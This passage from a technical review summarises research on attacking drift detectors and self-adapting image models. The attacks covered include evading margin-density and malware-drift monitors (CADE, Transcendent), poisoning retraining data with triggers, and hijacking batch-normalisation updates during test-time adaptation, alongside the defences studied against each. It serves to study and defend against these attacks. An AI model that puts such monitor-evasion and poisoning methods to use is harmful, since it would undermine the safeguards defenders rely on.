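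Training on several domains may have helped, but it is unclear from these results how much. Moving from photographs to sketches is a larger shift than moving to a new set of photographs, so a similar loss could mean that the varied training helped. But it could also reflect a weaker attack, since Alhamoud and colleagues limited the attacker to changes of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget and half the ImageNet one. Separating these effects would require training networks on one domain and on several, then testing both on the same unseen domain with the same attack.

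The wildlife photographs are a clear exception to the hopeful conclusion. At familiar camera locations, the attack fooled the adversarially trained network on 26% of the images it had classified correctly, but at an unseen location this rose to 86%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unattacked images at the unseen location by almost 17 points.

The hospital result matters most for monitoring. On images from an unseen hospital, the network's clean accuracy fell by only 4 points, but its robust accuracy fell by 22. A detector that tracks the error rate on ordinary cases would show the small drop in clean accuracy and miss most of the loss in robustness. Measuring that loss requires attacking the model on labelled images from the new hospital.

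The visible size of a shift was also a poor guide to how much robustness survived. Like Kumar and colleagues, Alhamoud and colleagues added random noise to inputs to obtain a certified radius for each image, within which no change can alter the prediction. They then compared domains by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a neural network extracts. Photographs were the PACS domain furthest from the others, yet robustness carried over to them best, and for one type of change the average certified radius was larger than on the training domains. A drift detector based on such a distance could therefore give its strongest warning about a shift that does no harm to robustness.

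### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Such failures may occur partly because adversarially trained models rely more on spurious features, as the linear-regression theorem predicts. Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in twenty adversarially trained ImageNet models, which covered two network sizes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and five budgets for each attack. They compared these models with ordinarily trained networks of the same sizes.

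Moayeri and colleagues first measured clean accuracy under two kinds of shift. Corruptions such as noise and blur affect an object and its background alike, so the correlation between them survives. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, they compared the share of its ImageNet accuracy that each model kept after a shift. Under corruption this share was about the same for all models, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. That fits the theory, although rotation and viewpoint could also be responsible.

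ImageNet-9 contains objects cut out of their original images and pasted onto backgrounds from either another image of the same class or a random image. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a model relies on the background. This drop was larger than the ordinary network's for nine of the ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks, but for only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One of the ℓ2 models lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

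Waterbirds is a set of composite images in which 95% of the training examples show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these images. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models then lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when bird and background did not match.

Moayeri and colleagues also added noise separately to the object and to the rest of the image, using two more image collections. Models trained against stronger ℓ2 attacks became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object. For ℓ∞ attacks, this happened in only one of the two collections. The evidence is strong for ℓ2 attacks but weak for ℓ∞ attacks, where five or six models out of ten is little better than chance. The theory predicts this kind of difference, but its prediction for ℓ∞ attacks depends on the scale of the spurious features.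 They did not measure that scale for these backgrounds, so their explanation of the mixed ℓ∞ results remains a conjecture.

Their last experiment showed why an ordinary robustness test would not reveal the problem. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint correlated with the class, and trained ordinary networks on them. When the tint still matched the class in the test images, a stronger correlation gave higher accuracy under attack. So a model can score well on attacked images by relying on a feature that will fail after the next shift.

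### Shifts under which adversarial training helps

When a shift leaves such correlations intact, adversarial training can improve clean performance. Croce and colleagues found that many robust models, particularly those trained against ℓ2 attacks, classified corrupted CIFAR-10 images much better than an ordinary model did. On their leaderboard, models with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher clean accuracy on shifted images. But the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy on unshifted images too, so this trend does not isolate the effect of robustness.

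A more recent and more direct comparison uses sound recordings, which the networks process as images of frequency over time. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that people had made of individual birds. They tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in seven places, with different equipment, background noise and several species calling at once. The score is average precision across species, where 1 is perfect. Adversarial training raised the mean score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples.

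The gains varied between sites. At one with heavy noise and overlapping calls, the scores rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32. At another, one network stayed at 0.25 and the other fell from 0.24 to 0.23. Larger estimated shifts tended to bring larger gains, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for two versions of the training. With only seven sites, these correlations are too weak to rule out chance.

It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Besides altering the inputs, Heinrich and colleagues disturbed the network's weights during training and penalized it for changing its answer when the input changed. The ordinary networks had none of these additions, so any of them could account for the gain. Both networks also share an underlying architecture, and other types of model may respond differently.

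Adversarial training improved clean scores but gave little protection against direct attack. It used changes of up to 0.1 on the scale of the processed recordings. Attacks of size 0.05 that aimed to cause classification errors left every network with less than 1% of its performance. At 0.01, the better network kept about 15% after adversarial training, compared with 3% after ordinary training. Protection was much stronger against attacks that aimed to distort the network's internal features, where it kept 56% at 0.05, compared with 2% after ordinary training. In this study, adversarial training mainly served to vary the training data, and a defender could not rely on it to stop attackers.

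### Effects on confidence and drift detection

Adversarial training can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Croce and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence can be used to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from pictures of other objects, house numbers and textures. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were generally worse at this than ordinary models. Those trained against ℓ2 attacks were about as good as ordinary models, and one trained for both robustness and detection was better.

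Most of the ℓ∞ models were also underconfident. On average, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence removed much, but not all, of this gap. These images belong to new classes, so they differ more from the training data than most drifting inputs do. But several of the detectors described earlier use the classifier's uncertainty as their score. An engineer who replaces an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one should therefore test the drift detector again, because the new model may resist attacks better but make changes in its inputs harder to detect.

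## Experiments that attack drift detectors

A drift detector can help an attacker by missing a change, which leaves an outdated model in use, or by raising a false alarm, which may cause the model to retrain on data that the attacker supplied. The early experiments on both errors used simulated streams, in which the researchers designed both the attacker and the defence. A study from August 2026 tested attacks on two published detectors using real malware collections, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time.

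### Margin density

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed tracking margin density, the share of inputs that fall close to a classifier's decision boundary. If a classifier has no explicit margin around the boundary, one can train many models on random subsets of the features and count the inputs on which the models disagree.

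The training data give the expected density and its standard deviation. If the density averages 10% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, the method flags possible drift when the density rises above 13% or falls below 7%. It requests labels only after such a flag and retrains the classifier only if accuracy has dropped. Changes far from the boundary seldom affect predictions, so ignoring them avoids many false alarms.

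Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) showed how an attacker can defeat a drift detector that monitors the density of inputs in a classifier's margin. Their simulated attacker probes the classifier, trains a set of models on its outputs, and discards any attack input that these models don't classify as legitimate with high confidence. The remaining inputs fall well outside the margin, so the density inside it barely changes.

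The experiments used streams of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. Probing began after 1,000 inputs and the attack after 10,000. The data were artificial clusters, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. The margin density detector missed the attack in all four datasets.

### A hidden second model

One remedy is to keep some of the useful features out of the classifier. Suppose legitimate inputs have feature values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can discover by probing that both matter and will send (1, 1), which is indistinguishable from a legitimate input. If the classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so probing it can't reveal that the second feature matters.

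Sethi and Kantardzic therefore rank the features by importance and deal them alternately into two sets. One set trains the model that answers users. The other trains a hidden model whose answers nobody outside sees. An attacker who has learned to fool the first model will often fail to fool the second, so the two start to disagree. The method tracks a running average of disagreement:

PD(t) = λ·PD(t − 1) + (1 − λ)·d(t)

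Here d(t) is 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree, and λ was 0.998 in the first experiment. If disagreement normally averages 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and an attack raises it to 50%, the average passes the three-standard-deviation limit after about 35 inputs. The method then requires 500 labels to check whether accuracy has fallen.

The table gives accuracy over the whole stream. The hidden-model version shown here deals out the features afresh when it retrains.

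| Data | No updates | Margin density | Hidden model | All labels available at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Half of each stream came before the attack, so an overall accuracy of 74% on the mouse movements implies about 50% during the attack, when the classifier was missing nearly all the malicious inputs. The hidden-model method needed labels for only 2.5% of the stream. When the attacker returned five times, each time probing the latest model, margin density raised no alarms on two datasets and two on each of the others, while the hidden-model method raised five on every dataset.

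Disagreement between models also helps to choose which inputs to label. In an artificial stream with 5% malicious inputs and a limit of 25 labels, random selection produced a retraining set that was 4% malicious, or about one example. Taking up to half of the labels from inputs the models disagreed on raised the malicious share to 48%, and the F1 score over the stream rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

Splitting the features lowers accuracy. On the phishing pages, a classifier with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two models that each used half the features was 92.1% accurate. On two collections of email with 499 features each, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

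The simulation favours the defender in two ways. Legitimate inputs never change, so a rise in disagreement almost always means an attack, whereas in a real stream it could come from ordinary drift. The attacker also learns only by probing the classifier, though someone with a collection of legitimate emails or apps could work out which features matter without querying it. Splitting the features again after an attack exposes some of the previously hidden ones, and Sethi and Kantardzic advise against it where the old split still works. They left attacks on the retraining data to later research.

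### Poisoning that imitates or masks drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied such attacks. What they call adversarial concept drift is poisoning that imitates drift or masks it. They distinguish two types:

- **Instance-based poisoning** inserts separate corrupted examples, such as examples with the wrong label. These do not cause a false alarm, according to Korycki and Krawczyk, but they make the model adapt too slowly or too strongly to real drift.
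- **Concept-based poisoning** inserts a coherent group of examples that looks like a genuine new distribution. It can trigger retraining when nothing has changed. During real drift, it can make the model adapt to the wrong distribution or prevent it from adapting at all.

Either type can also use up a labelling budget, since unusual examples look informative to active learning.

A detector that ignored all unusual data to protect itself from attacks would also miss real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes steadily more common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the data. A patient attacker with enough resources could violate that assumption.

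Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of its training data. It works on small batches of labelled examples:

1. The network encodes each example and tries to rebuild its features and label. The reconstruction error is √( Σ(x − x̃)² + Σ(y − ỹ)² ), where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt features and label.
2. The method averages this error over the batch and fits a trend line to the averages of recent batches.
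3. A statistical test checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it does not, the method reports drift.

The error includes the label, so unlike a detector that uses only inputs, this one can in principle react to a pure concept shift.

Two additions protect the network's own training. One limits how much examples with extreme losses can change the network's weights. The other gives every input feature a noise model and a gate that excludes the feature when its value looks corrupted.

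### The Relative Loss of Robustness

To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk defined the Relative Loss of Robustness at poisoning level l as

RLR(l) = (M₀ − M(l)) / M₀

M₀ is performance on the clean stream, and M(l) is performance on the poisoned stream. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 0.25. The losses at several levels are then combined into one number.

The published scores don't fit this definition. A loss should be low for a good detector, but Korycki and Krawczyk rank the highest scores as best. Their formula for the combined number also divides by the number of levels twice when the levels have equal weights. With five levels, the result could never exceed 0.2, yet some scores reach 0.95. The scores are probably the share of performance that each method kept, and the comparison below uses that interpretation.

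The experiments used six artificial and six recorded streams, including network intrusions and particle physics data, with between 1 and 9.6 million examples each. Instance-based attacks gave 5% to 25% of examples a random wrong label. Concept-based attacks inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. All the detectors controlled updates to the same kind of decision tree. The best-ranked of the five rivals applies the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to recent and older data. Averaged over the twelve streams, the scores were:

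| Poisoning | Labels available | Best-ranked rival | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Instance-based | 5% to 30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Concept-based | 5% to 30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The two protective additions account for most of the advantage. Without either, the network's score, averaged over full and sparse labels, was 0.58 against instance-based poisoning and 0.35 against concept-based poisoning. Limiting extreme examples helped more against instance-based attacks, raising the score to 0.71, and the gates helped more against concept-based attacks, raising it to 0.60.

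Korycki and Krawczyk report that under concept-based poisoning, every competing method ended up doing worse than random guessing. This is surprising because even 100 false concepts amount to only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of a stream. They suggest that the false concepts dominate the classifier's updates, which is plausible if each one triggers retraining, but an effect this large needs replication.

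The attacks were also generic. Random wrong labels are ordinary label noise, and nobody designed the artificial concepts to get past the gates. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of robustness to bad data than of robustness to an attacker who knows how the detector works.

### How CADE scores a file

Error-rate tests and margin density check a whole stream for change, as do the two-window tests for which Hinder and colleagues built undetectable drifts. Malware analysts also need to know which files to inspect. CADE and Transcendent, the two detectors attacked in 2026, score each file separately.

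*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The training loss combines a penalty for poor reconstruction with a contrastive term, which compares pairs of training files. The contrastive term pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space, so that each class forms a tight cluster, and pushes files of different classes apart until they are at least a set distance from each other.

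For a new file, CADE measures the distance d to the centre of each class and converts it to a score:

score = |d − median distance in the class| / typical deviation from that median

Dividing by the typical deviation accounts for some classes being more spread out than others. If benign files have a median distance of 1.0 and a typical deviation of 0.2, a file at distance 2.0 scores 5. CADE flags a file if its lowest score over all classes exceeds 3.5, so a flagged file fits no known class.

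CADE is designed mainly to find new malware families. In a test with a security company, it trained on 10 families and detected files from 160 unseen families with an F1 score of 0.95. None of those files had been altered to fool CADE.

### How Transcendent scores a file

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed Transcendent as a faster successor to an earlier system, Transcend. It asks how unusual a file would be as a member of each class. The p-value for a class is the share of its training files that are at least as unusual as the new file. Two numbers follow:

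- Credibility is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted.
- Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a file has p-values of 0.32 for one class and 0.08 for the other. If the classifier predicts the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. Low credibility means a file resembles few training files in its predicted class, so the system rejects the prediction and sets the file aside for an analyst.

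Whether a detector flags a file depends on how it measures "unusual". A common measure is distance from the classifier's decision boundary, with files close to the boundary counting as unusual, whereas CADE uses distance to a class centre. In an invented example with a single compressed feature, benign training files lie evenly between 1 and 3, malware lies between −3 and −1, and the boundary is at 0. An attacker pushes a malware file to 8. It is then 6 units from the benign centre, twelve times the benign files' median distance of 0.5, so CADE gives it a very high score. But it is also further from the boundary than any benign file, so Transcendent, using boundary distance, gives it the highest possible benign p-value, 1, and a malware p-value of 0.

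### An attack on classifier and detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier combined with each of these detectors. The detector ranks files from a later month by drift, and an analyst inspects the top 500 and blocks any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware file benign and the detector ranks it below the top 500.

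The experiments used Windows programs from the Bodmas collection and Android apps from AndroZoo. The analyst inspected about 500 files from the later months of each dataset, which was 8% of the 6,212 Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 Android files. At the earlier estimate of 80 files a day, this would take a little over six days per dataset.

The attacker has a tenth of the defender's original training data and uses it to build substitute models. The attacker searches for a universal perturbation, a single change that can disguise any malware file. This change may only add to a file, since removing parts could break it. For the Windows programs, the attacker can change only 17 of 2,381 features. One version of the attack tries to make a substitute classifier classify malware as benign. Another moves malware towards the centre of the benign class in a substitute autoencoder.

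The table gives the attack success rate against the classifier alone, averaged over 30 runs. The Windows limits are on a scale where each feature's training values run from 0 to 1.

| Largest change allowed | Attack built on a substitute classifier | Attack built on a large substitute autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Windows, 0.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Windows, 0.75 | 100% | 99.99% |
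| Windows, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Android, 100 features | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 94.9% |

With the classifier alone, an attacker loses almost nothing by making larger changes to a file. When the drift detector CADE was added, Yang, Lie and Papernot found that enlarging an already large change could lower the attacker's rate of evading both the classifier and CADE. Very high feature values create patterns unlike anything in the training data, so CADE's autoencoder places these files far from the benign centre. CADE therefore ranks them among the most drifted files, even though the classifier labels them benign with high confidence.

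The joint rate fell faster for the attack built on a substitute classifier, which ignores the distance to the benign centre. For the Android apps, the rate fell when the attacker went from 50 to 100 features. It could rise again at 200 features, but the attacker was then choosing from the 1,000 most informative features instead of the top 200, so the better choice of features may matter more than their number.

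### Why the same attack works better against Transcendent

When Transcendent used the same kind of autoencoder, the ranking of the two attacks reversed, and large changes designed to fool a substitute classifier had higher joint success than those designed to approach the benign centre. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to distance from the boundary. A file pushed deep into the benign region is far from it, as in the example above, so Transcendent treats the file as typical.

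Joint success was much higher still when Transcendent took its measurements from the last hidden layer of a classifier instead of an autoencoder. Training a classifier does not force a wide gap between benign files and malware, so an attacker can move files across more easily. The classifier also uses the features in that layer to make the decision that the attacker is trying to change. A detector that reuses those features is therefore likely to fail on the same files as the classifier, although it appears to provide a second check.

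### Poisoning the detector as well

In a second experiment, the attacker poisoned the retraining data with correctly labeled benign files that all contained the same change, called a trigger. A model that learns to associate the trigger with benign files may later classify malware containing it as benign. Checking the labels does not expose this attack, because they are correct.

The attack worked very well against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, the largest change had a 100% success rate both with 100 poisoned files in a balanced training set of about 35,000 and with none, so smaller changes better show what poisoning adds. With the change limited to 0.25, adding 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.5%. With 50 Android features, 4,000 poisoned files raised it from 72.1% to 87.8%.

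More poison could reduce joint success against detectors built on an autoencoder. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each poisoned file accurately, so it must keep the files apart in the compressed space. Room near the benign centre is limited, so as poisoned files accumulate, the network learns to place files with the trigger further out. Malware carrying the trigger also moves outwards and looks more drifted.

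This protection depends on the network and the data. The table gives the average CADE score, measured against the benign class, of files with the trigger. In these tests, the attacker's substitute autoencoder had the same structure as the defender's. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Data and autoencoder | Least poison | Most poison |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 8 compressed numbers | 504 | 1,016 |
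| Windows, 128 compressed numbers | 3.66 | 1.88 |
| Android, 8 compressed numbers | 61 | 71 |
| Android, 128 compressed numbers | 59 | 91 |

The Windows rows compare 100 with 1,000 poisoned files, and the Android rows compare 500 with 4,000. For Windows programs and the larger autoencoder, more poison made the files look less drifted, which is what the attacker wants. The smaller autoencoder's protection is a side effect of its limited capacity, so an engineer who enlarges it to describe files more accurately could remove the protection without noticing.

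The experiment also assumes that the defender retrains on the files that look most drifted to the detector. An attacker can therefore get a poisoned file into the next training set by making it look unusual enough, even if an analyst has checked its label.

### How much protection a second objective gives

The results support pairing a classifier with a detector trained on a different objective. An attacker who considers only the classifier can then change the inputs too much and become easier to detect. This resembles Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden model, which works because the attacker has optimized against a different model.

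But an attacker does not have to make the largest change allowed, so the fall in joint success at large changes does not limit what an attacker can achieve. The highest point of the joint success curve is what matters to the defender, and an attacker can look for it by testing changes of different sizes on substitute models. Yang, Lie and Papernot also built each attack from only one substitute model at a time. They did not test attacks that search for a change that fools a substitute classifier and also keeps the input close to the benign centre of a substitute autoencoder.

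Their definition of success may favour the defender when many attacks arrive together. A disguised file counts as caught if it looks more drifted than the 500th most drifted file in the ordinary month, however many other disguised files also do. If 2,000 of them passed that mark at once, the analyst could still inspect only 500. But all the disguised files carry the same change, so an analyst who recognized it in one might be able to block the rest. The experiment does not model either possibility. Changes tailored to each file would be harder to block this way, and Yang, Lie and Papernot report similar success rates for them.

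The attacks changed lists of features instead of working programs. Changes to the Windows files were restricted to 17 features, so someone could probably produce real files to match. The study also assumes that an attacker can add any of 16,978 features to an Android app without breaking it, which is much less certain.

Each collection also included only one later month of data, two months after the training data ended. CADE and Transcendent both use those training data to define what is normal, so they become outdated along with the classifier. As ordinary new software drifts away from the old benign files, it will take up more of the analyst's 500 places, which may make it easier for attackers to keep disguised malware out of them. Testing this would require repeating the attack over many successive months without retraining the detector.

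## Experiments that attack models updating themselves during use

In the malware experiments, an analyst inspected suspicious files before the model learned from them. Test-time adaptation skips this step, because the model learns from unlabelled inputs as they arrive. This saves time and labour, but it lets anyone who can submit an input influence the update. In experiments on images, attackers who controlled 5% of a batch could often choose the label the model gave to another user's unaltered image. They did much less damage when they had less access to the model or when the model updated more cautiously, although newer attacks are somewhat more effective under these conditions.

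### How a model adapts without labels

Many image networks contain batch normalization, a step that puts each internal feature on a common scale:

normalized value = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is the feature's value for one image, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned adjustments. An ordinary network keeps the μ and σ from its training data, which no longer fit if fog lowers the contrast of every image. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recomputes μ and σ from each incoming batch, often 200 images, which removes much of the shift.

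A method called Tent also adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. Lowering entropy makes the model more confident in its top prediction, which helps if that prediction is usually right but can reinforce mistakes. Self-training, a similar method, has the same risk because it uses the model's own predictions as training labels.

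Updating a model during use can greatly reduce its errors. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), Tent lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 43.8% to 19.7%. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent for ImageNet, it lowered the rate from 82.1% to 63.5%. But updates can also increase errors, even without an attack. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, Tent had an error rate of 60.3% after adapting to a series of corruptions, compared with 46.2% for the same network without adaptation.

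### How two images can change the other eighteen

Suppose that in a batch of twenty images, a feature has the value 4 for six images, 5 for eight and 6 for six. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 0.77. An attacker replaces two of the images whose value is 5 with images whose value is 25. The mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to 6.05. The table gives the normalized values of the benign images, leaving out γ and β. The last column uses the median, which is still 5, instead of the mean.

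| Value | No attack | Attack, mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.29 | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.29 | −0.17 | 0.16 |

With the mean, all eighteen unaltered images end up below zero, including those that were above average. The gap between the highest and lowest also shrinks from 2.58 to 0.33. The next layer of the network therefore receives very different numbers for these images.

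### The distribution-invading attack

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) first showed that an attacker can use this weakness to control predictions on other users' inputs. In its distribution-invading attack, the attacker chooses one benign image in a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then adjusts the malicious images step by step until the adapted model assigns that label to the chosen image. The attack differs from ordinary evasion because it leaves the target image unchanged, and from ordinary poisoning because it requires no access to labelled training data.

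The table gives the range of success rates across six adaptation methods:

| Malicious images per batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | not tested | not tested | 58–81% |
| 10 (5%) | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 20 (10%) | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 83–93% | almost 100% | not tested |

Wu and colleagues designed the malicious images to exploit only the recomputed batch statistics, so the attacker did not need to know which adaptation method the defender used. The attack could also target honest images in general. With 10% malicious images on ImageNet-C, it raised the error rate on honest images from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods reported. A version designed to avoid detection succeeded against its target image on CIFAR-10-C more than 75% of the time, while lowering accuracy on the other honest images by only about 2 points.

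### Defences for the batch statistics

One defence is to start from an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when 8 of the 200 images were malicious, but with 32 malicious images the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adaptation still improved these networks' accuracy on corrupted images, but adversarial training can make a network much less accurate before adaptation. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, compared networks on unseen image styles from the PACS collection. Without attack or adaptation, an adversarially trained network classified 58% of the images correctly and an ordinary one 80%.

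Wu and colleagues also blended the batch statistics with those from training. When the training statistics had 60% of the weight and the network was adversarially trained, 20 malicious images succeeded only about 20% of the time. Accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only when that weight exceeded 60%. At 60%, the blended mean of a feature shifts by 40% of any change in its batch mean, whether fog or an attacker caused the change.

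In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch mean with the median. They proved that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within a limited range as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. When the defender recomputed only batch statistics, the median lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C, where 20% of the images were malicious, and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C, where 10% were. Without an attack, it raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C.

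The theorem covers only the centre of the data. MedBN still measures spread by averaging squared distances, so extreme values can inflate it. This is why the benign images in the example stay centred on zero but become very close together. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended well but lowered accuracy substantially.

Discarding uncertain inputs did not stop the attack, because the malicious images tended to produce confident predictions and so passed the filter. When 20% of a CIFAR-10-C batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that got through two such filters were malicious.

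### Results with less access to the model

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can read every other image in the batch before designing the malicious ones. Su and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the danger because, in a cloud service, the weights stay on the server and change with each update, and users cannot read each other's inputs. An attacker also cannot keep testing attacks on the same model, because each query may change it.

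Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the original network, which may be public, and the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on these answers and uses it to design malicious images whose internal features resemble those of ordinary images. This resemblance makes the damage more likely to spread to other users.

Su and colleagues tested two kinds of malicious image. One makes the model spread its probability over all the wrong classes, which causes large updates in methods that minimize entropy. The other makes the model confident in a wrong class, so the image can pass a filter that removes uncertain inputs. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images. Su and colleagues call these attack success rates, but the figures include mistakes the model would have made without an attack.

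| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, with less access | Worse of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

When the attacker had less access, the older attack lost most of its effect, but the new attacks still left Tent with an error rate far above the 43.8% of a network that never adapted. On ImageNet-C, the more damaging attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still slightly below that of a network that never adapted.

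CoTTA and ROID were much harder to damage. Both keep a running average of the model's weights, so a single update has little effect. Su and colleagues added three protections, one at a time, to a simple entropy-minimizing method. Under the attack that spreads probability, discarding uncertain inputs lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9%. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image lowered it to 20.1%, and averaging the weights lowered it to 19.8%. Under the attack that causes confident errors, discarding uncertain inputs helped less, lowering the error rate from 54.1% to 46.2%, but all three together lowered it to 20.2%.

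These protections do not seem to reduce accuracy on this benchmark, since CoTTA made fewer errors than Tent even without an attack. But an attacker may need less access than Su and colleagues assumed. *R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack that reuses inputs the model has already misclassified and can make a continually adapting model collapse over time. Ordinary users could also cause this collapse by accident.

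### Attacks limited to inputs with a trigger

An attack that lowers a model's accuracy overall is often easy to notice, and one that pushes a whole class towards one label makes that label suspiciously common. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only images with a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. The triggered images can belong to any class and come from other users. The attacker submits different images, which alter the model's update so that it gives every triggered image the same wrong label.

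The attacker has the original network but cannot read other users' images or the current weights, and does not know the adaptation method. To prepare the attack, they repeatedly divide their own images into stand-ins for triggered, malicious and ordinary images, and adjust the malicious changes until they work across many divisions.

When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the attack succeeded between 67% and 97% of the time across three datasets, two triggers and five adaptation methods. Without the attack, fewer than 4% of triggered images received the chosen label. Success averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was close to 10% in most batches.

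Natural shift made the attack easier, so adaptation can be most dangerous under the severe shifts where a defender most needs it. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C with the wave trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 55% under the mildest corruption to 77% under the most severe.

The attack barely changes how often the model predicts each label, so a drift detector that tracks only those frequencies would probably miss it. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured changes in the entropy of predictions and in their consistency when an image is altered. Both measures were almost the same with and without the part of the attack meant to avoid detection. A defender with a record of normal behaviour might therefore detect the attack by monitoring consistency.

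Existing defences varied in how well they stopped the attack. Against MedBN, it still succeeded about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the fact that malicious images designed for ordinary batch normalization also shift MedBN's median-based statistics. The attacker also controlled half the batch, and the median's guarantee holds only when the attacker controls less than half. CoTTA lowered the success rate to about 13%, but the attacker raised it to about 41% by blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images while designing them. This did not require tailoring the attack to CoTTA.

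### Attacks that spread between devices

In federated learning, devices train local copies of a model and send their updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model without collecting the data. If the devices also adapt during use, an attacker can poison one device's updates and affect the others. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, simulated ten devices, five of them malicious, with half of the malicious devices' images poisoned. The table gives accuracy on honest devices for CIFAR-100-C:

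| Method | Updates shared, no attack | Updates shared, attack | Updates not shared, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 68.1% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| CoTTA | 65.9% | 50.7% | 61.7% |

The attack removed nearly all the benefit of adaptation, since a network that never adapted was 53.2% accurate on the honest devices. The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10-C, lowering Tent's accuracy from 81.2% to 78.0%.

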